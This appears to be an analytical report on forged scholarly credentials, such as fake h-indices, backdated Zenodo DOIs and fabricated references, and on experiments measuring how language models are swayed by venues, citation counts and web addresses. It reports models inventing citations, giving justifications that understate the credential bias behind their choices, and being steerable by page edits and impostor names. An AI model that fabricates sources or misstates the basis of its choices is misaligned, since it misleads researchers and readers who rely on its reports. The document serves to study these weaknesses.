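By 8 April 2010, tools that calculate metrics from Google Scholar were giving Antkare an h-index of 94. One ranked him the 21st most cited scientist, behind Freud (1st) and ahead of Einstein (36th). Labbé pointed out that someone could do the same for a real person, to promote or discredit them. Google Scholar may have changed its rules since then, but the experiment casts doubt on the OMICS impact factors, which relied on the same search engine.

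Someone can inflate a real researcher's record by buying citations or posting preprints that exist mainly to cite that researcher's work. This is harder to recognise than Antkare's nonsense. In *A researcher's unusually high h-index* (2026), the information scientist Vincent Larivière reviews one researcher's metrics and calls them "definitely suspect". A high count can justify suspicion, but finding out whether anyone arranged the citations requires examining the citing papers.

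Fake papers can also get into more selective databases, though less easily. The same issue of the ISSI Newsletter mentions an apparently computer-generated conference paper from 2010 that was included in both Scopus and Web of Science. The newsletter also shows that fraudulent work can still be cited long after it is exposed. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, whose manipulated results led to a series of retractions, published his last paper in 2002, but his work still received 94 citations in 2009.

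### Real DOIs for journals that don't exist

Obtaining a DOI requires no deception. Maiberg (2026) notes in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can create one on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo registers its DOIs with DataCite, a registry similar to Crossref. The uploader fills in the rest of the record, including the journal in which the paper supposedly appeared.

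Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for papers from the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Both titles have websites, but neither has an exact match in Crossref's records. Of the 1,661 papers they found, six came from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs and listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite's timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Uploads had previously run at one or two a month, then reached 991 in March.

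A researcher who archives an old paper also gets a new DOI with an old publication date, so the gap in dates doesn't by itself prove deliberate backdating, though Brzozowski and Chung say it does. The other evidence is more convincing. An archived paper normally links to the publisher's version, but none of the 1,655 records did. Together with the sudden burst of uploads, this points to an automated operation.

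The authors' names are weaker evidence. Brzozowski and Chung first asked language models to invent experts, and found that the models often gave the same few names. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, answered about two-thirds of 30 such requests with "Elena Vasquez", while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 6%. Vasquez is the most frequent author in the Zenodo records, even though the search did not use her name. But she appears on only 77 of the 1,655 records with dubious journals, or about 5%, and none of the other frequent names is one that the tested models tend to invent.

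A forger can make up an author's credentials just as easily. "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models favour, appears with a fabricated Max Planck affiliation on a paper in a journal on Beall's list.

These DOIs work when a reader clicks on them, unlike the unregistered ones on the two journals' websites. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 papers, but any service that collects records from DataCite could still pick them up.

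### References to papers that don't exist

Language models have also made it easy to fill a reference list. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. It found that in 3,030 responses the models never produced formal citations unprompted, so all the fabrication followed a request to cite. The fabricated citations named fewer authors on average than the real ones.

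Many of these invented references now appear in published papers. *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (Lin, 2026) recounts that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University became interested in them after a journal editor found one in his own commentary. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish the commentary and had checked the references because he knew that chatbots invent sources, but he missed one that did not exist.

Topaz and colleagues then screened about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the procedure. The team compared each reference with the database record for its identifier. When the two didn't match, they searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted the reference as fabricated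 if none of them listed it. About 91% of the references their system flagged were actually fabricated.

An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references across 2,810 of them. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

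Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one 2025 cancer paper had 18 out of 30. All 18 suited its narrow surgical topic and named real urologists as authors. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles, which researchers and the writers of clinical guidelines rely on for summaries of a field.

The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have reached print. According to Practical Neurology, the audit could not determine the cause. Topaz and colleagues also suspect paper mills, which sell ready-made manuscripts. In one surgical journal, they found 11 papers from 2025 by the same two core authors, with a total of 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria.

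The true number of fabricated references is probably much higher. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in preprints and journal articles against several databases. Some real references fail to match because of a typing error or an obscure source, so the researchers measured how often this happened before chatbots became common and counted only the excess. For 2025, they estimate 146,932 invented references across three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the archive Topaz's team used.

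For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. Zhao's method can include these references, but it estimates the excess of failed matches, so it can't show that any particular reference is fake and would also count failed matches with any other new cause. Both studies found a steep rise, and that finding is more reliable than either total.

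Existing checks stop few of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to the preprint server arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to publication in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review. A journal's standing made little difference, except that the top tenth of journals had noticeably fewer invented references and the bottom tenth had noticeably more.

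Repeated citation can also make an invented paper look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for papers that don't exist. Their method accepted a reference as real if several papers had cited the same title, so it would have missed invented papers cited that often. A person or an AI agent that searches for the title and stops at the first result could also mistake an invented paper for a real one.

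### What each forgery costs

Most of these markers are easy to fake, because whoever publishes the paper can add them without approval. The removal times below come from individual cases, except for references, where Topaz's team checked every affected paper. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

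| Marker | Cost to fake | Who checks it | How fast a fake is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed status | An author's fee | Medline and similar indexes vet journals, but outsiders rarely see the reviews | The OMICS case took 31 months from complaint to ruling |
| Names of editors | Nothing | The people named, if they find out | At least 11 journals still listed Szust after she had withdrawn |
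| Journal title and ISSN | A website | Readers who find the real journal's site | Unknown |
| Impact factor | Nothing if invented, or a seller's fee | Readers who consult Clarivate's list | A court temporarily barred OMICS from deceptive practices about a year after the complaint, and its final order in 2019 banned false citation claims |
| Citation count and h-index | For Antkare, 101 generated documents and a web page | Selective databases vet journals, while Google Scholar indexed Antkare's papers automatically | Unknown |
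| DOI | Nothing | Zenodo's uploaders enter the journal and date themselves, but DataCite records the true registration date | All 1,655 DOIs were still active in May 2026, one to two months after most were registered |
| References | Nothing | Some editors and reviewers, but rarely as a routine | Publishers had not acted on 98.4% of affected papers by the time of the audit |

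## How models choose between papers: journal names, citation counts and badges

Someone who asks a chatbot for a paper on a topic usually sees only the one or two that the model picked from a longer list of search results. A paper the model doesn't pick can't influence the reader, so a forged journal name or citation count could first have an effect here, by helping a paper get chosen. Experiments show that models favour papers with better credentials, but the effect is smaller than it looks from the headline figure, and some of the preference is sensible.

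### The same abstracts with different credentials

Jinadu and colleagues collected 1,250 computer-science papers on 25 topics and wrote ten research questions for each topic. For each question, they gave a model a list of ten papers: three of high standing, three of middling, two of low, and two recent ones. Each entry gave the paper's title, abstract, year, citation count, venue (the journal or conference), and its authors' h-indices and affiliations. The model had to recommend the one paper that best addressed the question.

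The team also gave the models two altered versions of each list. In one, the team swapped the credentials of papers of high and low standing. For a question about product reviews, it swapped the details of a paper from NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, with those of a paper from a little-known engineering publication. The NAACL paper had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167, while the other had 60 citations and a highest author h-index of 7. In the other version, the team inflated the credentials of papers of middling standing, raising one paper's citations from 22 to 110 and its highest author h-index from 4 to 77. Everything else in the list stayed the same.

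Eight models answered the 250 questions with three versions of the list and three wordings of the instruction, giving 17,898 usable responses. The table shows each model's flip rates, measured against its own recommendations for the same questions and instructions when the list showed the true credentials.

| Model | Flip rate after swap | Flip rate after inflation | Difference (points) | Picks of inflated papers, relative to chance |
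|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 | 1.10 |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% | 17.5 | 1.06 |

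The three large commercial models changed their recommendations least. GPT-4o mini, a smaller commercial model that the team tested separately, had a flip rate of 37.6% after the swap, within the range of the small downloadable models. Across all eight models, the flip rate also varied by subject, from 15.7% for questions about attention mechanisms to 57.8% for questions about text summarisation.

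### How much of the flip rate is noise

Jinadu and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, which normally make answers partly random, and asked each question once per version of the list. They never repeated an unaltered list to measure how often the answer changed by chance. The overall flip rate of 39.2% after the swap therefore combines the effect of the credentials with an unknown amount of random variation.

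Inflating a few papers' credentials is unlikely to make a model more consistent, so the 21.7% flip rate in that condition is about the most that noise alone could produce. The flip rate under the swap was 17.5 points higher. For DeepSeek-R1 8B, the difference was only 6.5 points, which suggests that much of its high flip rate is noise.

The standing of the recommended papers points to a similar figure. The next table groups papers by their true standing, whatever credentials they displayed.

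| | High standing | Middling standing | Low standing | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the list | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Picks with true credentials | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Picks after swap | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Picks after inflation | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Papers of high standing lost 19.6 points after the swap. Random variation would have moved picks in every direction and left the shares roughly unchanged, so the credentials must account for at least half of the 39.2%. Even with poor credentials, these papers still received slightly more than their share of the picks, perhaps because their abstracts suited the questions better or because the models recognised some famous titles from training.

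### Whether the changes follow prestige

To find out which way the recommendations moved, the team gave each paper an authority score:

authority score = 0.353 × venue + 0.292 × median author h-index + 0.187 × highest author h-index + 0.137 × citations + 0.031 × affiliation

Each component runs from 0 to 1 within a topic. The weights come from a pilot in which three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) chose among ten entries with the same title and abstract but different credentials. A regression estimated how strongly each credential predicted the choice. Venue was the strongest predictor. Affiliation had a slightly negative effect, close to zero, so its weight is based only on the size of the effect, without the sign.

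Although the entries differed only in their credentials, the five components predicted the choice weakly. The regression's McFadden R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the predictors are useless, was 0.033. The pilot also left out the commercial models, so it can't show that venue affects their choices most.

After the swap, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher authority score. If the models were simply attracted to prestige, this figure should have been above half. Jinadu and colleagues say this happened because the swap disturbed both ends of the list and scattered the models' choices. After the inflation, 68.2% of the changes went to a higher-scoring paper, which they call direct evidence of attraction to authority. That result held under most other weightings of the score, but it disappeared when the score counted only citations (51.4%).

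The 68.2% covers only the recommendations that changed, and the overall gain for inflated papers was small. Models picked them 27.1% of the time, 1.06 times the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them less often than chance. The source of the 25.6% is unclear, because the team also describes a single inflated paper in each list of ten, which a random choice would pick 10% of the time. A comparison with the unaltered lists avoids this problem and also shows a small gain. Papers of middling standing, the group that received the inflated credentials, rose from 20.8% of picks to 22.8%.

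Losing good credentials therefore seems to have hurt a paper far more than gaining them helped, so forgers would gain little by making a middling paper look outstanding to these models. They might gain more by making a worthless paper look ordinary, though the experiment didn't include any worthless papers.

### Telling models to ignore prestige

The instruction had three wordings, to test whether telling the model to ignore prestige was an easy remedy. The neutral wording asked for the best paper. The mild one told the model to judge only technical contribution, method and relevance, and to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one added venues to the list of things to ignore and told the model to judge solely by the abstract.

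| Instruction | Flip rate after swap | Justifications mentioning authority |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction lowered the flip rate in all eight models, by 12.9 points on average, but mentions of authority in the models' justifications fell more, by 24.0 points. Jinadu and colleagues call this difference a "say-do gap" and warn that anyone who checks for bias by reading a model's explanations will underestimate the bias.

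The warning is sound, but the size of the gap means little. Both the mild and the strong instruction also told the model what to put in its justification, so a model could comply by changing only its explanation. Some of the flips were probably noise, which no instruction about prestige would remove. The explanations were also a poor guide to which kind of credential influenced the choice. Venue had the largest effect in the pilot but made up less than 3% of the mentions of authority, while citation counts made up 38%.

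The mild instruction raised the flip rate in all three large commercial models, by 4.8 points in GPT-5.4, 4.4 in Gemini 3 Flash and 2.4 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the rise of 3.9 points across the three models together is (p = 0.02). One possible reason is that the mild instruction didn't mention venues, so the models could rely on them more heavily. One run per question is too little evidence to conclude that such instructions backfire in general.

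Neither instruction made much difference when the credentials were inflated. The flip rate was 21.8% with the neutral wording and 21.0% with the strong one. The team concludes that prompting doesn't help models resist inflated authority. But most of those flips may have been noise, in which case an instruction had little to correct.

### Preferences among named journals

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero for *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, so sampling noise is less of a concern. They had ChatGPT write two paraphrases of a recent preprint's title and abstract, and attributed each to a different venue from a set of 50 leading journals and conferences in five fields. They then asked models which version belonged on the reading list for a university seminar. The twelve models were mostly small: GPT-4.1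 mini and nano, Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini, and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

Many of the models clearly favoured certain journals, depending on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. This is sensible, since editors who can judge a clinical trial have no special ability to judge image recognition research. Other preferences were harder to justify. *Nature Human Behaviour* ranked highly in every field, and *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist machine-translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

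Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, but in the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues the most capable models were the least affected by credentials. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. If two versions describe the same research, the venue is almost the only basis for choosing between them, and larger models have learned more about venues. More capable models are better at choosing by content when the abstracts describe different research.

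Khan and colleagues also replaced the venue's name with its h5-index, which is the h-index of the articles it published in the last five complete years. The models consistently preferred the higher number. They were less consistent about the credentials of news outlets. Some favoured outlets with more followers and others those with fewer. Models also treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years.

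The h5-index result is the closest these experiments come to testing a ranking badge. It shows that a number can influence a model's choice even when the model doesn't know which journal the number belongs to. Preferring the higher number is reasonable if the number is true, and the experiments used real values. But the models couldn't check them, so an invented number would probably have influenced them just as much.

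The 2025 workshop version of *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* also included badges of good and bad reputation, awards and endorsements by critics. According to its abstract, models tend to prefer articles from reputable sources, but the abstract gives no separate result for badges. The 2026 version reports only on followers, age and the h5-index. Neither version establishes whether a label such as "Q1 journal" would change which paper a model picks.

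Models also tended to treat different forms of a source's name, such as its full title and web address, similarly as long as the forms looked alike. Khan and colleagues point out that an impostor could exploit this. Hijacked journals, which the experiments didn't include, already use names nearly identical to those of real journals.

Instructions were also unreliable in a separate test, in which models chose between three news articles on each of 3,855 events. Telling the models not to be swayed by preconceptions about the outlets did little to change their choices, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

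### Agents that search the web

In both experiments, the researchers decided which papers the model would see. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let twelve models run their own web searches and choose from up to ten results. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are newer than any that Jinadu and colleagues tested. They handled 2,536 requests for academic papers, as well as shopping and hotel booking tasks.

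The team compared results from different websites that met the same requirements of a request, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. Every model selected results from arXiv more often than those from an average site, by 16 to 34 percentage points. The gap was 16 to 47 points for the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. Every model selected results from the blogging platform Medium less often than average, by 5 to 26 points.

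These preferences could reflect differences in the results themselves, so the team also swapped only the web addresses shown beside pairs of results. Models chose the same title and text 8.8 to 21.4 points more often with a favoured site's address than with an avoided site's. The difference was 14.1 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 13.5 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

A favoured site could also outweigh a better match. Song and colleagues examined pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the weaker match came from a favoured site and the stronger one from an avoided site, models selected the weaker match in 48% to 70% of these cases, depending on the model. When the sites were the other way round, models selected the weaker match in at most 9% of cases.

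Part of this preference comes from reading the request correctly. The users had asked for papers, but the team left "is a paper" off its list of requirements, reasoning that every answer would be one. A blog post on the right subject could therefore count as an equal or better match. A model that chooses an arXiv paper over the post is giving the user what they asked for. The web address helps identify which result is a paper, which would also explain some of the effect of swapping addresses.

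The popularity of arXiv also shows that peer review alone doesn't explain these models' choices. ArXiv posts papers without it, and Jinadu and colleagues gave arXiv preprints the lowest venue rating in their authority score. An address on a well-known preprint server may therefore help a false paper more than the name of an obscure journal, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

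The results agree with the earlier sign that poor credentials matter more than good ones. In most models, coming from an avoided site hurt a better match's chances more than coming from a favoured site helped a weaker match's.

Song and colleagues tested how such preferences might arise by training three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shop names. The training rewarded the models for choosing the product that better met the request, and one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the pairs. When both products met the request equally well, the models chose that shop about half the time before training and 70% to 75% of the time afterwards.

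The team calls this a shortcut, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If a shop has usually had the better product and two offers are otherwise equal, its record is a fair way to choose between them. The shortcut becomes over-trust when the record is no longer accurate, or when a model relies on it despite a visible difference in quality.

In another shopping test, the product descriptions left out the price that the request had asked about. Adding the same acceptable price to both products made five models less likely to choose the favoured shop, by 2.8 to 28.3 points, while telling the models that a web address had no relation to price made almost no difference. People also rely more on cues when they lack information about the content, as the two-route theories of persuasion predict.

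### Recalling references and reviewing papers

Models also choose between papers when they write reference lists from memory. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues, who found that models strongly favour highly cited papers and prestigious venues in these lists. The models also preferred more recent papers and shorter titles.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular papers more than the human authors had, confirming the preference found in earlier work. They also cited older papers more, which conflicts with the earlier finding on recency and may reflect the different task. The tendency to cite popular, older papers was strongest where the human authors were contrasting their work with someone else's, a purpose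 for which people more often cite recent and specialised papers.

Neither result shows that a model trusts citation counts, because the model isn't shown any. Famous papers appear more often in training text, so they are easier to recall. But if researchers accept these suggestions, popular papers will gain still more citations for reasons unrelated to their quality, and a high count will become weaker evidence that a paper is good.

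Affiliation, which had almost no effect in the pilot by Jinadu and colleagues, appears to matter more when models act as peer reviewers. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that models favoured papers from prestigious institutions. The models also generated stronger publication records for authors at those institutions.

The difference may come from what other information the model is given. A manuscript under review has no venue or citations yet, so the author's institution is one of the few credentials available. In the pilot, the institution appeared next to h-indices and a citation count, which are more informative about the authors and the work.

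Preferring a paper is also different from believing it. AuthorityBench, which tests how models judge claims, found no effect of venue prestige. Schuster and colleagues studied the separate problem of documents that contradict each other.

### Adding citations to a web page

Companies have a commercial reason to study which pages AI search engines pick. Many already use search engine optimisation, editing their web pages to rank higher in search results. In 2024 Aggarwal and colleagues proposed a version for AI search called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. According to Jinadu and colleagues, Aggarwal's team reported that adding citations, statistics, quotations or authoritative phrasing to pages made them up to 40% more visible in the answers. If so, anyone could promote a false page by adding a few references.

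But when Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) later compared methods of this kind across several tasks and subject areas in *C-SEO Bench*, they found most of them largely ineffective. Traditional SEO, which moves a page higher in the list the model receives, worked significantly better. The gains from a method also shrank as more competing pages adopted it.

*C-SEO Bench* is the better guide to whether such editing works in general, because it covers competition between pages and the 40% was the largest gain rather than a typical one. However, it tested question answering and product recommendations, not the choice between scientific papers. Its results suggest that a forger would gain more from getting a page near the top of the search results than from adding references to it. Ranking high is easiest on a subject few others have written about.

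## What citations and scholarly style do to a model's judgement of a claim

A model can recommend a paper without accepting the paper's claims. Researchers test belief by giving a model a claim, with or without a citation or an official style, and recording whether the model accepts it. In a 2024 experiment, adding scientific references had little effect on the models of the time. More recent experiments have found larger effects, but fabricated citations made several models more doubtful, even about true claims.

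### Adding references to web pages

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used GPT-4 to write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and took from each page the passage that best matched the question. They called the dataset ConflictingQA and tested Llama 2 on a version with 238 questions and 2,208 passages. In each test, a model had to answer a question using only two passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They showed each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its tests in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

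The team then edited the "yes" passages and measured how their win rates changed. For some edits, they had another model, Claude Instant, change the style by adding references to scientific sources, using technical language, or making the tone more objective or more confident. Other edits made the passage more relevant to the question, for example by adding keywords or a sentence that made the answer obvious. The simplest of these put "The following text is about the question" at the top, followed by the question. As a control, the team added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

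Compared with the control, the style edits, including the scientific references, either made no difference to the win rate or lowered it. The relevance edits raised it substantially, even when they only repeated the question. The models (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant) all date from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and overlook features that matter to people. But the models may have been right to ignore these references. The researchers told Claude Instant to add them without changing the content and gave it no sources to cite, so it had to recall some or make them up. The experiment also left out most other markers. The models saw only the text of each passage, without its web address, date or page headings, so a journal's name could influence them only if the passage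 mentioned it.

Some of the gains from relevance are also unsurprising, because a sentence that makes the answer obvious clarifies the passage's position as well as making it more relevant. Repeating the question is better evidence that relevance itself has an effect, because it adds nothing to the argument.

When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate each passage's credibility from one to five, the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. A model therefore won't necessarily follow the documents it rates as highly credible.

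### Fabricated citations on true and false claims

A later benchmark, FalseCite, showed a clearer effect. According to Khurana and colleagues, Mao and colleagues built it in 2025 from 82,000 prompts that paired false claims about science and general knowledge with fabricated citations. The citations consistently increased errors in the three models tested. Citations chosen at random had the most effect on the smaller models, while citations related to the claim had the most effect on GPT-4o mini.

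Because every claim in FalseCite was false, the result doesn't show whether the models deferred to the citations or whether the citations made their answers worse whether a claim was true or false. AuthorityBench, the benchmark by Khurana and colleagues, can help distinguish the two because half its claims are true.

AuthorityBench has 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, medicine and law. The general-knowledge claims are short statements based on Wikipedia. The others come from multiple-choice questions, where the correct option makes a true claim and a wrong option makes a false one. The team paired the claims with real and fabricated citations to make 220,564 prompts, and also tested each claim without a citation. Each citation gave an author, a venue and a year. The team used 40 templates to add citations to claims, for example as a footnote or after the words "According to".

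Three small models answered the full set of prompts, and four others answered a balanced subset of 15,000. The team gave a separate model, Qwen3-8B, the correct verdict on each claim and had it label each answer as a hallucination or not. The table lists hallucinations as errors, and its first four columns of figures cover the 15,000 prompts that all seven models answered.

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation | Reported rise (points) | Errors on false claims, no citation | Errors on false claims after adding a fabricated citation |
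|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.83% | 43.76% | 22.29 | 39.89% | Fell by 13.85 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.63% | 37.27% | 19.64 | 21.01% | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.13% | 47.11% | 14.98 | 17.00% | Fell by 6.52 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.53% | 22.73% | 10.20 | 11.21% | Rose slightly |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.89% | 40.63% | 3.81 | 21.51% | Rose slightly |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.00% | 24.14% | 3.66 | 42.24% | Rose slightly |
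| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.04% | 16.28% | 3.23 | 19.40% | Hardly changed |

For Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 4B, the reported rise is up to 0.9 points smaller than the difference between the two columns before it. The team probably calculated the rise from a baseline on the full set of prompts.

In Khurana and colleagues' study, fabricated citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, and each increase was statistically significant. They also say that every model made the most errors when a true claim had a fabricated citation, but their figures contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of false claims without any citation, compared with 24% of true claims with a fabricated one. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 19% and 16%.

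More accurate models were not reliably more resistant to the effect of citations. Without citations, GPT 5.4 mini made fewer errors than Gemma 3 4B, but adding citations increased its errors on true claims by five times as much. None of the seven models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, and the team leaves larger frontier models to future work.

### Doubt about true claims

None of the seven models showed the pattern expected of deference, which is more errors on false claims and fewer on true ones.

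The reverse happened in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 100 true claims and 100 false ones. At the rates in the table, it would make about 49 errors without citations, 32 on true claims and 17 on false ones. With fabricated citations, it would make about 58, 47 on true claims and 10 or 11 on false ones. The total rises by only about nine because the model rejects more true claims but accepts fewer false ones.

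The best evidence of over-trust comes from the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, whose errors on false claims rose by up to 4.6 points. But their errors on true claims also rose, perhaps because a citation gives a model more to get wrong, such as what the invented paper found.

The two benchmarks give opposite results for small models from OpenAI. Fabricated citations increased GPT-4o mini's errors on false claims in FalseCite but reduced those of the newer GPT 5.4 mini in AuthorityBench. Newer training may have made GPT 5.4 mini less likely to trust citations. The difference could also come from the prompts, since FalseCite used a single template and AuthorityBench used 40.

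### Citations that do not fit the claim

Some of the doubt may have been justified. The sentence "According to Smith (2014), the human heart has four chambers" makes one claim about the heart and another about Smith. If Smith never wrote this, a model could reasonably call the sentence false, even though the heart does have four chambers. AuthorityBench could count that answer as an error.

The effect of the templates is consistent with this explanation. Templates that began with "According to" a source caused the most or second-most errors in five of the seven models. Those that gave only an author's name and a year, which draw less attention to the source, caused the fewest errors in six of the seven, and sometimes fewer than no citation at all. The gap between the best and worst formats ranged from 4 to 17 points across models. No format was safest for every model. Footnotes, for instance,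 reduced errors by 2.6 points in Gemma 3 4B but increased them by 5.5 in Phi-4 Mini.

Many citations were also a poor match for their claims. By design, half came from a different domain, so a legal claim might cite a medical paper. Even within a domain, a real citation didn't necessarily support its claim. For example, the science claims came from exam questions, while the real science citations came from a separate collection of research papers.

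The problem was most serious for general knowledge. Wikipedia statements have no scholarly citations of their own, so the team used citations to papers from the other three domains. The "real citation" condition for general knowledge therefore cited real papers on other subjects.

General knowledge also had the highest error rates. Llama 3.1 8B misjudged 77.9% of true claims with fabricated citations, Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 77.4% and GPT 5.4 mini 68.9%. The borrowed details affected only the real citations, so they can't explain these figures. But people rarely cite a journal article for an everyday fact, so even a plausible citation may have looked odd.

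Real citations increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points in GPT 5.4 mini. Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations cause the problem whether or not they are fabricated. However, citing a real paper on an unrelated subject is still misleading. Testing whether accurate citations cause the same harm would require pairing each claim with a paper that supports it.

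The results for law suggest that it matters whether a citation comes from the same domain as the claim. Citations had the smallest effect on legal claims, often too small to be statistically significant. In all seven models, legal citations disrupted judgements of these claims less than citations from other domains did, and the difference was significant in five. DeepSeek V3.2 misjudged 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and 35.7% of those with a citation from another domain.

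The team suggests that case names and legal abbreviations make models apply a stricter standard of evidence. It also suggests that low error rates without citations left little room for an increase, but a low rate has more room to rise. A simpler explanation is that a court case is the right kind of source for a legal claim, so it gives the model less reason for doubt.

Mismatched domains can't explain everything, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about as many errors with citations from the claim's own domain as with those from another, with differences of no more than 0.54 points, yet its errors on true claims rose by 15 points. Either citations in general make it more likely to reject a claim, or it detected that even those from the right domain did not support their claims.

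### One label for several kinds of error

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as models denying correct facts, but their measure can't show how many were denials because Qwen3-8B gave each answer only one of two labels. An answer could be wrong because it rejected the claim, which is clearly doubt. It could also be wrong because it changed a detail, or accepted the claim and then described the findings of a paper that doesn't exist, and neither of those is clearly doubt.

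Qwen3-8B also couldn't look up the sources. The team gave it details about them and the correct verdict on each claim, which helped it assess the claim itself. But Qwen3-8B may have counted an answer as a hallucination just for repeating an invented citation. If so, fabricated citations would raise the error rate even when a model judged the claim correctly.

Two researchers checked 1,500 of the answers, and the team reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the labels were fairly consistent, but it isn't evidence that they measured denial. The team could settle that by recording whether each model accepted the claim separately from what it wrote about the source.

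### Prestigious journals and author names

AuthorityBench drew its citations from 480 venues at four levels of prestige. Prestige made almost no difference to error rates. With fabricated citations, each model's error rate varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points between levels, and none rose or fell steadily with prestige. On general knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate varied more, by 7.8 points, but again without a steady trend.

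The regional origin of author surnames also made little difference. Results varied by 0.7 to 1.9 points across seven world regions in the three models that answered every prompt. Older citations caused slightly more errors than recent ones, by 2 points at most.

The result for prestige may be less conclusive than it looks. The team appears to have combined true and false claims in this analysis. Deference to famous journals would reduce errors on true claims and increase them on false ones, so the effects could have cancelled out.

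In other experiments, venues did affect which papers models recommended. Those models could compare the papers' venues, but a model judging a single claim has no second venue to compare. It may also have enough information about the claim to judge it without the venue.

### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Hospital notes are not scholarship, but they have some similar markers of authority, such as technical language and a professional author. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues tested whether models would accept false medical claims in such notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the health system where most of the work took place, describes three kinds of material:

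- real discharge notes, to which the team added one false recommendation
- common health myths from the discussion site Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios written and checked by doctors

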